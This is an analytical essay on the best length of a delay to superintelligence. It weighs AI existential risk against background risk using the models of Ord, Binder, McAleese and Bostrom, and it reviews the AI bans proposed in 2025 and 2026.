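Slower safety progress makes the best delay longer, but only up to a point. If AI risk hardly falls at all, waiting reduces it too little to make up for the background risk. On Ord's figures, however fast AI risk falls, the best delay is at most about 255 years if that risk starts at 50 per cent, or 42 years if it starts at 10 per cent.

Once a delay passes its best length, each further year does more harm than good, but even a much longer delay can be better than building AI today. On Ord's figures, a delay that removed a 50 per cent AI risk would be worthwhile if it lasted less than 760 years. For a 10 per cent AI risk, the limit is about 115 years. A delay reaches its limit when the other existential risk built up during it equals the AI risk it removes, so these limits are the same as Ord's median survival time and the time it takes, on his figures,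 to use up a 10 per cent risk budget.

It is also safer to wait too long than to stop waiting too soon. With Ord's background risk and an AI risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is 40 years, which gives a 95.5 per cent chance of a good outcome. Stopping 20 years early lowers that chance to 91.5 per cent, and waiting 60 years too long lowers it by about as much, to 91.3 per cent.

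If the background hazard never falls below some fixed level above zero, the model implies that people should eventually build AI however dangerous it is, because a catastrophe from another source would otherwise be certain. This no longer follows if the hazard can fall towards zero. In the earlier example, where the hazard starts at 0.1 per cent and falls each year by 1 per cent of its current level, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of never suffering a catastrophe. AI whose risk stayed above 10 per cent would then not be worth building now. The model also assumes that safe AI would end all other risks. If it removed only half of them, each year of delay would add half as much avoidable risk, and the best delay would be longer.

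### A delay of a thousand years

In 2022, McAleese guessed that advanced AI built that year would have a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He also guessed that each year of alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend, would lower this by one percentage point. Ord's figures for natural hazards, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics add up to about 0.003 per cent a year, roughly one three-hundredth of that yearly reduction. McAleese therefore wrote that humanity could delay superintelligence by 1,000 years without accumulating much state risk, meaning risk that builds up over time.

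On those figures, a 1,000-year delay would add only about a 3 per cent existential risk. But McAleese's estimate of AI risk reaches zero after 50 years, so the other 950 years would add nearly all of that 3 per cent without reducing AI risk any further.

The 50-year figure depends on his guess that AI risk would fall by the same amount each year, with the last percentage point as easy to remove as the first. The last problems in a field are more often the hardest. If the risk started falling at the same pace but fell each year by 2 per cent of what remained, the best delay, given his figures for state risks, would be about 290 years.

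McAleese rejects a delay of hundreds or thousands of years because of the risk from other new technologies. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and other human-made risks total about 8 per cent a century. If that rate stayed constant, these risks alone would reach nearly 60 per cent over 1,000 years. A 50-year delay still looks worthwhile, since it would add about 4 percentage points of risk from these sources and cut the risk from AI by 50.

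He also suggests that speeding up AI might reduce total risk if the other technologies are more dangerous than AI. By Binder's rule, we should compare yearly changes, since totals can mislead. Suppose AI has a 5 per cent risk that falls by half a percentage point a year, and everything else has a risk of 10 per cent a century. The other dangers are larger in total, but waiting a year raises the chance of safe AI by about 0.5 percentage points and adds only about 0.1 percentage points of risk from everything else.

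### Meeting AI before other dangerous inventions

The order in which technologies arrive can matter too. If safe AI comes first, it might protect people from later inventions, so humanity would face only the risk from AI. If the other inventions come first, humanity has to survive them and then AI.

If AI has a 10 per cent risk and the other inventions together have an 8 per cent risk, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90 per cent with AI first and 83 per cent with AI last. But McAleese points out that bringing AI forward leaves less time to make it safe. At his rate of one percentage point a year, bringing it forward by about seven years would raise the risk from AI to 17 per cent and cancel the advantage. On these numbers, it could be worth hurrying AI by a few years so that it comes before an invention that is about to arrive, but not by decades.

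The argument also works only if AI can prevent harm from the other inventions soon after AI arrives. McAleese prefers to slow those inventions and leave AI's timeline unchanged, which could bring the same benefit with fewer drawbacks. A ban on mirror bacteria, for example, would help without shortening the time available for alignment research.

### The limit for people now alive

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asks what would be best for people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that safe superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. That gives an average of 1,400 more years. If building it immediately has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

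(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

The simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but people who can also choose to wait should accept much less risk. Bostrom's formula for the best date to build it is close to Binder's, but uses a person's own chance of dying, 2.5 per cent a year, in place of humanity's background hazard. If AI risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay for people now alive is about 9 years, when the remaining risk is about 19 per cent. For humanity as a whole, the table gives a delay of 40 years and a remaining risk of 0.9 per cent, using Ord's figures.

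Bostrom's more detailed models shift the best date for advanced AI but leave the general picture the same. Someone who values benefits less the later they come should usually wait longer, because centuries of extra life then count for less. But if life after AI would also be much better than life today, an earlier date can be better for that person. People who dislike risking the years they already have should wait somewhat longer. The old, the ill and the poor have less to lose, so they should generally prefer an earlier date than the young and comfortable.

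In his more detailed models, safety research speeds up sharply once researchers have a system capable of AGI to test, and slows again as they use up the easier problems. The best plan is then often to build such a system quickly and pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. If tests can show how dangerous the system is, the length of the pause should depend on the results.

### Future generations, other medicine and the promised benefits

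Bostrom deliberately leaves out people who do not exist yet. He notes that the risk in his model can be read as the expected share of humanity that AI kills. A 10 per cent chance that everyone dies therefore counts the same as the certain death of a tenth of humanity, although only the first threatens the species. In a 2003 paper he had argued that, for the sake of future generations, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. He planned to consider future generations in the new paper too, but says in a preface that he set that part aside and might never write it.

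Even a modest concern for the future lengthens the best delay. If someone values humanity's later future at ten times what people now alive would gain from safe AI, the best delay rises from 9 years to about 33, assuming Ord's background risk and the same fall in AI risk from 50 per cent.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, also objects that the models leave out what living people want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but Häggström fears politicians will use it as if it did. That worry seems reasonable, because a figure like 97 per cent is easy to quote.

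People may also be able to live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments would justify a longer wait, but he treats them as a variation on his models and does not estimate how likely they are. If ordinary medicine cut the yearly chance of death by 90 per cent, the best delay in the example above would rise from 9 years to about 32. A ban on advanced AI would not necessarily prevent such advances, since most proposals would allow medical research and specialised software to continue.

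The 97 per cent limit also depends on how much life AI would add. If success added only 20 years to the average of 40 that people have left, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33 per cent. Uncertainty about whether AI would cure ageing makes little difference. With even odds that safe superintelligence gives people 1,400 years or no extra time, the limit is still 94 per cent, because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40.

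### Governments with more to fear

Governments, like individuals, might accept more risk from AI than humanity should. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war might estimate that risk at 1 per cent a year. If AI risk falls by a tenth each year, that government would build AI once the risk fell to 9 per cent, while humanity as a whole should wait until it fell to about 1 per cent.

This can make safety research backfire. Suppose building AI carries a 12 per cent risk and a newly published method cuts it to 8 per cent. The government now has a reason to build AI straight away, although waiting would still be much better for everyone else. Binder concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

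In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), those who worry most about existential risk and about a rival's weak safeguards have the strongest incentive to race, even if their own safety work is poor. The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives more reason for hope, because each state has a threshold of catastrophic risk above which self-interest alone makes pausing its best response to a rival. The two results are compatible, because a state may race when it thinks the danger comes mainly from its rival's AI and pause when it thinks any superintelligence would be too dangerous. A government's beliefs about AI could therefore affect the length of a delay more than its concern for humanity does.

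### What a long ban would be for

In the models, safety improves steadily while people wait. Yudkowsky and Soares want a long ban because they think it hardly improves with today's researchers. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on their book's website, they compare the field to alchemy, whose practitioners could not tell real knowledge from the illusion of it. An alchemist who was wrong could try again, but Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity may not survive its first serious mistake with superintelligence.

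Yudkowsky and Soares currently consider enhancing human intelligence the most promising option. They argue that people somewhat more capable than Einstein or John von Neumann might notice their own errors before seeing the results, and would have ordinary human motives, which AI lacks. They report that several biotechnology researchers see promising approaches, but they themselves are very uncertain whether the plan would work and want humanity to invest in other options as well. They concede that a group of enhanced people might try to seize power, and suggest choosing visibly altruistic people and enhancing them slowly.

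McAleese also warns that enhanced researchers would probably speed up AI development. He still thinks enhancement might help on balance, because people can build AI by trial and error, while making it safe may take more foresight. The speedup would matter less under an effective ban.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve the problem. If the enhancement technique works only on embryos, the children must also grow up. A hypothetical plan might take 60 years, with 15 to develop the technique, 25 for the first children to grow up and train, and 20 for their research. That delay would add about 5.3 per cent of background risk on Ord's figures, or 0.5 per cent on the superforecasters'. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 90 per cent would gladly accept either, but someone who puts it at 10 per cent and trusts Ord's other figures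 would break even only if the plan removed about half of the AI risk. Treatments for adults could save most of the 25 years.

Binder's rule can lead to the wrong decision here because it covers only the next year, and a plan whose benefits come late has to be judged as a whole. If AI risk stays at 90 per cent for 40 years while the children grow up, waiting is pointless under the rule in each of those years. But if their research then cuts the risk to 10 per cent by year 60, the chance of a good outcome is 85 per cent on Ord's figures, compared with 10 per cent for building AI at once.

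Other people expect existing researchers and AI to make much faster progress. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models an AI company whose systems would go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, the danger would halve every 2.9 months at the model's fitted rate, a fall of about 94 per cent a year. Delaying development by up to a year to do safety research could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 8 per cent, even if the research were somewhat less productive than the fitted rate implies.

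The paper stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. A year or two of delay would bring most of the benefit if the paper's fitted rate is right, and a ban of several decades would be mostly wasted. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a year or two would achieve almost nothing. The best length of delay depends far more on who is right about this than on any plausible disagreement about asteroids or nuclear war.

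### The bans proposed in 2025 and 2026

The proposed delays range from a year to forever. The table shows how much background risk each would add, assuming a constant rate. Scher and colleagues say their proposed treaty could last for decades, so the table uses 50 years as an example.

| Proposal | Length | Risk added on Ord's figures | Risk added on the superforecasters' total |
|---|---|---|---|
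| Slower development by AI companies | 1 to 2 years | 0.1 to 0.2% | 0.01 to 0.02% |
| The slowdown favoured by the group behind *AI 2027* | about 10 years | 0.9% | 0.08% |
| *A Narrow Path* | 20 years | 1.8% | 0.16% |
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | 50 years | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence | permanent | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |

Each of the temporary delays is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by roughly the amount shown. For the shortest delay, a very small reduction is enough. The AI Futures Project has proposed capping the existential risk that each leading company may create, for example at 1 per cent a month. At that limit, one company would create as much risk in nine months as Ord attributes to all dangers other than AI over a century.

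The entries for a permanent ban assume that the background risk never falls and that no later generation repeals the law. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty with no end date, hope that people will eventually build superintelligence safely.

A delay has to cover every country that could build advanced AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would therefore start with these two countries and aim to include all others. Inspectors would track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

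The Sanders–Casar bill would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to approve advanced systems and would punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It would also direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would halt construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI.

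Among company leaders, Dario Amodei has proposed a slowdown that companies and governments would coordinate, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have said that development needs to slow down, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. But Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The same week, the United States opposed a global AI regulator at the Security Council, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

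Even if governments adopted a ban, it could make AI more dangerous. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security could move the work into secret military programmes, and that a pause could shift it to less cooperative countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI abilities could jump suddenly when the ban ended. McAleese adds that cheaper hardware would let more groups build superintelligence, including some with no money for safety. AI risk could therefore rise during the delay, in which case, under Binder's rule, a year of waiting would add more risk than the background risk alone. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is meant to prevent this by restricting both chips and research on better algorithms.

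Bostrom also fears that a temporary pause could become permanent. Each generation of leaders might prefer to leave the risk to the next, especially if one international body controlled the decision. The system used to enforce the pause could make the world more totalitarian. A fixed end date would reduce both dangers, but it could force people to build AI before they knew how to make it safe.
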